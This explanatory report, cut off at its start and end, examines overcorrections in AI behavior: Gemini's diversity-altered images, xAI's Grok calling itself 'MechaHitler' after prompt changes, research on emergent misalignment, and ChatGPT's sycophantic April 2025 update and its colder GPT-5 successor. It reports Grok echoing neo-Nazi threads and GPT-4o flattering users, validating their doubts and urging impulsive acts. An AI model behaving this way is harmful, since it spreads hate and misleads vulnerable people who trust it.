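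There is little evidence that this is a swing back from 2024, because nobody ran the same prompts on the 2024 version. Balestri also used Google's service for developers, where the instructions that shape the Gemini app may not apply. In the same study, 96.9% of the faces made by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 were white, although OpenAI had not gone through Gemini's scandal. If both companies' models draw white people by default, a shared cause, such as training pictures that mostly show white people, is more likely than a reaction to the scandal. The models differed on gender, with men making up 70.6% of the people in OpenAI's pictures.

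The software's racial categories also don't capture some variation. Gemini's faces had a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's and were darker on average, although makeup and warm lighting may account for part of the difference.

Gender stereotypes can persist in image generators after several years of attempted fixes. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared DALL-E 3's pictures of workers with employment statistics from Finland. Women made up 3.2% of the people DALL-E 3 drew in occupations where the real workforce is balanced, and 46.8% in occupations where more than 90% of workers are women. Ideogram, another image generator, came close to the real proportions in both groups, at 48.4% and 98.3%, so the skew was avoidable.

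### The order against "woke AI"

The false historical pictures remained a political issue long after Google withdrew them. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is an unnamed major model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. Its second is "another" model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Both descriptions match complaints about Gemini from February 2024, so the two examples may refer to the same product.

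According to the order, the pictures were false because training put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google also blames tuning for diversity, but describes a missing exception rather than a decision that accuracy mattered less. A company could fix wrongly ranked goals by reversing the ranking, but to fix a missing exception it would need a system that recognizes when the exception applies.

Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet the order's two principles. The first requires truthful answers and gives priority to historical accuracy. The second requires neutrality and forbids developers from intentionally building in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Hidden words that change the people in a picture could break the second rule, but might be acceptable if the user could read them. The order applies only to federal purchases, so it did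 not directly restrict the public version of Gemini.

All of the order's examples concern models that leaned too far toward diversity or inclusive language. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI's Grok had failed badly in the opposite direction.

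## Why did making Grok less "politically correct" end in praise of Hitler?

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Two days earlier, its maker, xAI, had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed the replies on a different set of instructions rather than this more obvious cause, and the timing mostly supports its account.

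### Pushes to the right

Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Gemini's historically inaccurate images reinforced that criticism a few months later. X users can tag Grok in a post and get a short public reply.

A 2023 audit found that Grok leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Grok's third version repeated familiar arguments against mainstream climate science. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler said in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* that earlier versions had not done this.

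According to xAI, individual employees made two of the changes that became public in 2025. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague, and the company removed the line (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early on May 14, and restored the previous version (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). It also began publishing the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

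The July changes grew out of a complaint Musk made in June, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Grok's answer was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On June 21 he asked X users for politically incorrect but true facts to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that secondhand smoke does not exist.

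xAI did have some grounds for correcting a leftward lean in Grok, though the answer that prompted this correction was a poor example of the problem. In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems piece by one of the study's researchers, reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing of all. These ratings measure how answers strike readers, and an accurate answer can strike them as slanted.

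### The first week of July

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". By Sunday the published prompt contained two new instructions. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

Grok's replies soon moved right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that it told a user electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Zvi's *No, Grok, No* reproduces an exchange in which someone asked the same about Republicans, and Grok replied that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad". *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* quotes another reply, in which Grok agreed that a particular group ran Hollywood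 and identified that group as Jewish executives.

The posts of July 8 were far worse. A troll account using the surname Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok singled out the surname with a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in another reply it approved of camps. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

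xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day. At about 3:13 PM Pacific time it disabled Grok's replies on X. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He also released Grok 4, which xAI had planned before the incident.

### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11, in a statement that *Groks instructies* reprints in full. It gave this sequence:

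1. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code upstream of the Grok account on X. The company described this as "independent of the underlying language model".
2. The update unintentionally added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired.
3. For 16 hours, these instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.
4. xAI switched off the account, deleted the instructions and tested the system on simulations of the threads that had set it off.

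The set contained 11 instructions. They told Grok, among other things, to be "maximally based" (internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions), to be extremely skeptical of mainstream authority, and to leave out links. xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that take out one part at a time to see what changes, and blamed three of the 11:

- Grok speaks bluntly and does not mind offending "people who are politically correct".
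- Grok should take in a post's tone, context and language, and its answer should match them.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating information from the post.

The first of these resembles the line that xAI had published on July 6. The second works quite differently, because its effect depends on what other people have written. A toy formula makes the difference clearer. Let *t* be how extreme a thread is, from 0 to 10, and let *r* be how extreme Grok's reply is:

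r = a + b·t

An instruction to be politically incorrect raises *a*, which shifts every reply by the same amount. An instruction to match the tone of a post raises *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, Grok's reply scores 1 in a neutral thread and 3 in the most extreme one. Raising *a* to 2 changes these scores to 2 and 4. Raising *b* to 0.9 instead leaves the score in the neutral thread at 1 but raises the score in the most extreme thread to 10.

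A chatbot with a high *b* can therefore seem normal to most users while it echoes neo-Nazis. Its replies also become part of the thread, so its next reply has more extreme text to match. This fits xAI's finding that the lines reinforced any leanings users had already brought out in Grok, including hate speech in the same thread. In principle, Grok would have echoed a far-left thread just as readily.

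### Rival explanations

Many observers blamed the line published on July 6. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argued that this line and the one about biased media had caused Grok's behavior, and NPR also traced the behavior to that weekend's update. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. xAI's staff presumably suspected the line too, since they deleted it.

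The timing fits the revived instructions better. The published line had been in place since July 6, and the Nazi posts peaked within hours of the code change on the night of July 7. A version of the line also returned a week later, and The Decoder's chronology of the summer's prompts mentions no second outburst. This isn't a clean test, because xAI had meanwhile taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The published update may still explain the milder posts about Democrats and Jewish executives. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), a TechCrunch report, places those posts shortly after July 4, which was probably before the old instructions came back.

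xAI's ablations are the best evidence for its own account, because they tested the lines directly. But the company published no results, and it had a reason to prefer an accident in the code to a mistake in its policy. It also left a puzzle. If xAI had used these instructions before, why had they not produced a MechaHitler then? Perhaps they were dangerous only in combination with the lines added on July 6, or with a newer version of the model. The statement does not address this.

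Musk's remark about compliance explains some of the posts, because the question about a 20th-century figure was leading and the neo-Nazi accounts were trying to elicit such replies. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted. Although compliance and tone-matching overlap, a chatbot can match the hatred in a thread even when nobody asks it to.

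Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that the deleted line was decisive. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that if one line in a prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause and Musk's explanation was only partly right. Messing spoke before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, so his doubts apply only to the published line.

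Training must have played some part, since a model not trained on Nazi rhetoric would be unlikely to produce it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models first learn from unfiltered online text and do not precisely understand their system prompts. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. But training on such text cannot explain why the behavior began on a particular morning. xAI also reported that no other service using its models was affected, which would be surprising if the company had retrained the model behind all of them.

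Most of these causes could have acted together. Grok learned the language in training, posts on X cued it to use that language, and the revived instructions told it to follow such cues. Only the instructions changed on the night of July 7, so they are the most likely trigger.

Grok therefore only partly fits the pattern of overcorrection. xAI pushed Grok to the right and an extreme failure followed in the same direction, but xAI says the immediate cause was an accident. One of the revived lines had the same aim as the July 6 correction, so the failure did come from xAI's wider effort to make Grok less politically correct, though probably not from that weekend's line alone.

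The software engineer Goedecke says Musk wanted Grok to move further right, but not as far as it went. That explanation fits the remarks about Democrats well but the Nazi posts less well, because an instruction to match the tone of a post has no political direction of its own.

### Could training have spread the hostility?

A small change could also produce a hateful character through *emergent misalignment*, in which a model picks up broad misbehavior from narrow training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

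The effect is large and hard to prevent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to make four models more resistant by changing their initial training data. All four still became misaligned after narrow training on each of three datasets.

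There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok before July 8 on the "facts" that Musk collected in June. If it had, this research would suggest how training on contrarian claims could make a model generally hostile.

The findings apply only partly to prompts, because a prompt doesn't change the model. The Nazi posts are also less surprising than the experiments' results. Insecure code has no obvious connection to hatred, whereas xAI had told Grok to cause offense and to match the tone of posts that were sometimes hateful.

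The survey describes researchers who found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to misalignment. When they added it to an ordinary, well-behaved chat model, up to 50% of the responses became misaligned, without any retraining. A normal model may therefore already contain a hostile character that a prompt might evoke, though nobody has shown that this happened in Grok.

### The New York Times's test

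The New York Times measured smaller shifts in Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions through the API under each of the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives the method and several of the answers.

| Version of the prompt in 2025 | Question | Grok's answer |
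|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Which side has been more violent since 2016? | It could not say without neutral statistics |
| July 6 | The same | The left has been associated with more violent incidents |
| July 8 | How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite |
| July 11 | The same | Two |

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025)). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

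Reusing old prompts this way is a good test of the prompts because it separates their effect from that of retraining. But it cannot show how Grok behaved in a hostile thread, because the Times asked its questions without one. In the toy formula, the Times measured *a*, and the Nazi posts probably came from a rise in *b*.

The split between economic and social questions suggests that prompts control a model's politics only loosely. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times, "It’s not that easy to control."

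### A brief retreat

The first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. On July 11, the company told Grok not to trust mainstream media and other secondary sources blindly. On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims.

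xAI maintained several prompts at once, and at least one of them had permitted such claims sooner. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt, issued around the time of the apology, that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer.

Together, the changes of July 6, 8 and 11 meet the definition of an oscillation, because they pushed Grok right, then left, then right again. But the whole period is better described as a series of pushes in one direction, with one extreme failure followed by a short retreat. xAI's aim stayed the same, and the deletion on July 8 was an emergency measure that lasted about a week.

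Two further problems with Grok 4 show that a model can take on opinions without being told to. When users asked for its views on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's. Willison doubted that the system prompt contained an instruction to do this, partly because Grok would readily repeat its prompt. xAI later confirmed that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what Musk or the company might have said. Grok 4 also had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about July 8 and answered "MechaHitler".

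xAI addressed both on July 15 by editing the prompt. Willison (2025) quotes a new line requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told the model not to search when a question concerned its own identity. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that the prompt still contained the line about politically incorrect claims, and that xAI had announced contracts with the US government the day before.

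### Grok's politics in 2026

Musk kept promoting Grok as the chatbot that was not "woke". When a test version of Grok 4.20 came out in early 2026, he called it "BASED" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Tests from the same year gave conflicting results about its political leaning.

In June, The Washington Post asked several companies' models more than two dozen political questions. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

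However, an average can hide large differences in how a model treats different users. Timoneda wrote scripts in which users revealed their politics, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran them on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each of five political identities. On his 0-to-10 scale, higher scores mean more support for legal abortion.

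Grok 3 avoided taking a position until users pressed it a second time, then told those on both sides roughly what they wanted to hear. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for strong liberals, whose answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 at each stage, but it still gave strong conservatives answers averaging 0.83. If refusals count as neutral, the change almost disappears, with overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Timoneda cautions that his data cannot show whether xAI intended the change.

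Grok 3 produced the posts of July 2025, so its readiness to follow users fits Musk's complaint about compliance. Grok 4.3 still shifted somewhat toward users' views on climate change. It scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong skeptics. It fully condemned Nazism every time to users who sympathized with it, even under pressure. These tests were private conversations through the API, which are less demanding than a thread full of neo-Nazis on X.

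In October, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US election races. It told them to give one name without hedging, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Grok chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Republican 92% of the time, while GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Grok answered 1,437 times and refused 375 times, according to the Taiwanese site yam News, so it named a Republican in about two thirds of all its answers. Both companies' consumer apps refused the same question.

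Convovo's result does not necessarily contradict the Post's, because the Post counted arguments, while Convovo forced the models to choose and let them search the web. Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts from X in 41%. With search turned off and the candidates' names and parties supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races. Much of its preference may therefore have come from its search results, though this version of the test also changed the question.

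Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests.

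## Did curing ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 make it cold?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and agree with nearly anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and many users complained that ChatGPT had turned cold. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after its launch.

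Training against flattery probably made ChatGPT's tone somewhat colder. But OpenAI changed much else on the same day, and some of the loudest complaints were about the loss of GPT-4o, which the company had removed without warning. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* nevertheless presents the coldness as a direct result of the training.

### What went wrong in April

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2, the company published a longer post-mortem. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked good when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs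 data probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Two changes that would not cause flattery individually can cause it when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the training scores an honest answer about a bad business plan 0.3 points above a flattering one. The thumbs signal alone would cut that lead by 0.2 points, and another change alone would cut it by 0.15, so the training would still favor the honest answer after either change. After both, the flattering answer would lead by 0.05, and the training would start to favor it instead.

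OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

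When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It called another user's plan to sell feces as a gag gift "genius" (Willison, 2025). More seriously, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks.

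| Check | What it covered | Outcome in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage, among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
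| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of the evaluations in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added that work to the process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mainly covered attempts to misuse the model, not excessive praise for people sincerely asking for advice.

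The A/B test had a different weakness. Its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on those ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good, so the result was hardly independent evidence. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

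Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but OpenAI's makes the team's warning sound weaker.

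OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, even though some experts disliked it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call". In its release notes, OpenAI had described the changes to GPT-4o's responses as "subtle".

### The patch and the rollback

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap while it prepared to restore the previous model. Willison (2025) compared both versions of the prompt, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user’s vibe", while the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Fortune, 2025).

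The old system prompt line resembles the instruction to match a post's tone that xAI later blamed for Grok's behavior in July. It may have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". But OpenAI did not confirm that this line was responsible, and its post-mortem mentioned the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Training was probably the larger cause, since OpenAI replaced the model even after changing the prompt. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that a new prompt would not fix the underlying problem.

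The rollback did not push ChatGPT to the opposite extreme. Apart from the edited prompt, it restored a version from late March that staff called GG, which also flattered users. In a post that Willison reproduces, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. It had advertised GG as giving slightly more concise answers with fewer emojis, so a model can evidently become plainer in style and still flatter its users.

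After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT offered to explore the idea metaphorically, then added that no evidence supported it literally. Grok answered the same question with "Nah". One exchange is weak evidence, but ChatGPT's answer was neither sycophantic nor cold.

OpenAI had stronger reasons than embarrassment to keep working on the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not link each case to a version of the model, but they describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer.

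OpenAI also promised to change how it released models. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. Behavior problems, including personality problems, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities, because one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Hands-on testing might catch a model that was too cold, but OpenAI did not announce a specific test for coldness.

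### GPT-5's sycophancy scores

OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly instead of relying on the system prompt, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal. It also added training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, according to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

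OpenAI's main test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. The scores appear to be the share of replies that were sycophantic, since OpenAI's launch announcement described a drop from 14.5% to less than 6% of replies. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

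The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April. If the withdrawn version was more sycophantic, as OpenAI believed, the drop from the peak was larger than in these figures.

The sycophancy results for GPT-5 have limits as evidence. OpenAI had trained the model to get a low sycophancy score, so a low score on a similar test partly reflects that training. The figures from real users are better evidence, but OpenAI called them preliminary and did not give the sample size. More important for whether ChatGPT became cold, both tests measure only sycophancy, not curtness or needless objections.

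When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but said it had more than halved sycophancy while making other measurable gains. It gave no satisfaction figure with this remark. The company described the new style as less effusively agreeable, with fewer unnecessary emojis, and said GPT-5 should feel like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence".

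### The launch

Users got GPT-5's new personality at the same time as other changes to ChatGPT. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models as the default for signed-in users, and a router now chose between the fast model and the reasoning model depending on the request.

The router failed on the first day. Altman said in an August 8 post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that it had been out of commission for "a chunk of the day" and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some first impressions of GPT-5 therefore reflected the fault. People disagreed about the router even when it worked. TheZvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that the automatic mode was a poor product for paying users, and that the fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy.

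Users complained about GPT-5 almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose work routines broke and others who suspected that the router was sending them to cheaper models. Many had lost a personality they were attached to. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression called the change a bait-and-switch and said the old model had "warmth and understanding that felt... human". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) also reports complaints about short, unengaging answers, slowness and tighter usage limits. According to Mezha's *OpenAI will change the "personality" of GPT-5 after user criticism*, people also found the new model too "corporate".

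OpenAI quickly gave in. In his August 8 post, Altman also said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by August 12 it was back in the menu for all paid users. Free users still had only GPT-5. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and said that people seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technologies.

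### Tone, length and agreement

"Cold" can mean several things. A chatbot can sound formal, write short answers, or refuse to take the user's side, and a change in one need not change the others. OpenAI's updates that year affected them differently:

| | April 25 update | April rollback | GPT-5, August 7 | August 15 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tone** | More effusive | Back to March's version | More formal | Slightly warmer |
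| **Length** | No clear change reported | Back to March's version | Shorter, according to users | No change announced |
| **Agreement** | Much more | Back to March's version, still too much | Less, in OpenAI's tests | No rise, according to OpenAI |

The August complaints were mostly about tone and length. They do not show that GPT-5 had started contradicting people who were right, which would be the opposite of sycophancy in the strict sense. TheZvi thought GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn’t great".

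Length is the hardest of the three to explain. TechCentral.ie reports only that some users suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to save money. The router could also have made answers shorter by sending questions to the fast model. Neither explanation involves flattery, but a short answer can still seem cold, particularly to someone used to a paragraph of encouragement before the advice.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 side by side. The conversations were about personal matters, such as dating or a need to vent. The evaluators did not know which model was which, so resentment at losing GPT-4o could not affect the results. Both models ran through the API, so ChatGPT's router could not affect the results either.

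Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. This gap doesn't show a clear preference, although Surge AI says it does. If the conversations were independent and people had no real preference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in eight. The evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's.

In the individual ratings, evaluators found GPT-4o more casual and emotionally intelligent and GPT-5 more professional. They marked both models as robotic more than half the time, and GPT-5 more often than GPT-4o. In one conversation, GPT-5 gave a person who wanted to vent a bulleted list of solutions and a follow-up question that felt automated. But GPT-5 was better at asking follow-up questions overall, and some evaluators thought this made it the better listener.

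Less agreement sometimes made for better advice. A person who had been on many unsuccessful dates heard from GPT-4o that they were "worthy of love, just as you are". GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback, and the evaluator preferred that. (Surge AI did not date the study, and it tested the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI keeps in line with ChatGPT. It may therefore have tested the model after OpenAI had already made it warmer, in which case the original difference in tone could have been larger.)

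If people who could not see the labels were almost evenly split, the new personality alone can hardly explain the anger of early August. The loss of GPT-4o explains more of it, since people can grieve for a retired model whatever its successor is like. Five days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had retired. Platformer reports that mourners spoke of missing its voice, although no one had complained that Anthropic had made Claude less flattering.

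It is unclear whether the training against sycophancy produced the smaller difference in tone, although OpenAI did train against this known failure and GPT-5 was more formal than GPT-4o. OpenAI could have tested this by training two versions of GPT-5, one with the sycophancy reward and one without, and asking people to rate their warmth. It has not published such a comparison.

The indirect evidence that reducing flattery made ChatGPT colder is mixed. OpenAI's remark about user satisfaction supports a link, because the company can see how people react when it reduces sycophancy. A link is also plausible because a grader that looks for excessive praise might mark down harmless friendliness too. But OpenAI also changed the style deliberately. It announced a refinement of style alongside the reduction in sycophancy, and it planned to use fewer emojis. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* describe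 the default personality at launch as "clear, neutral, and adaptable", so OpenAI may have intended some of the formality that users disliked.

GPT-5 was therefore probably an overcorrection in tone, though the evidence for what caused it is weaker than in Gemini's case. The April rollback was not an overcorrection.

### The return of warmth

Within a week of the launch, Altman promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The update came on August 15. OpenAI described the change as subtle and said warmth meant small acknowledgments such as "Good question" or "Great start", or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere".

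That definition is narrower than the description in the May post-mortem, which also covered validating doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The distinction between acknowledgment and unearned praise is real but hard to apply. For example, "Good question" is an acknowledgment if the question was good, but minor unearned praise if the chatbot says it every time.

OpenAI wrote that the update did not increase sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, according to the same internal tests described in the system card. The system card gives the general method and the scores for the version launched on August 7. OpenAI's announcement did not include a score for the warmer version or the number of conversations tested, so outsiders could not tell whether the score was identical or had risen too little for the test to detect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October,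 uses the August 15 version as a baseline for further safety tests, including a new one on emotional reliance, which is a different trait from sycophancy.

If OpenAI added some warmth in about a week without giving up the reduction in flattery, as claimed, that is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT had to be cold to be honest.

Some people doubted that warmth and flattery were different. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, treated the update that made GPT-5 warmer as a surrender to users who missed being flattered. Others had liked the colder model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes Mark Valorian, an X user who wanted ChatGPT to "dispense information parsimoniously" and accused OpenAI of sacrificing a silent majority to a vocal minority. Another user, Gosucoder,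 objected that the change was for people who form attachments to AI rather than use it as a tool.

Developers also had a practical objection. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses. The same developer had found GPT-5's "clinical" manner transformative for their work and worried that OpenAI would change the model again just before they released a product built on it. Another participant also liked the clinical style and hoped dated versions of the model would stay stable.

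Complaints can shift from flattery to coldness, as they did here, even after a modest change, but ChatGPT's tone did become more formal and then warmer again within eight days. If the formality was a deliberate response to the flattery of April, this was an oscillation in tone. ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users did not oscillate, since OpenAI reduced it in April and again in August, and says it then left it unchanged.

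In a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases*, Altman wrote that the "real solution", beyond the warmer default, was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more. GPT-5 had offered a limited version of this since its launch on August 7, with four optional personalities, including Listener, which OpenAI described as "warm and laid-back". Anyone who found the default too cold could have switched to Listener that day if they knew it existed, but it still would not have been GPT-4o.

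## Did ChatGPT's tone settle after the return of warmth?

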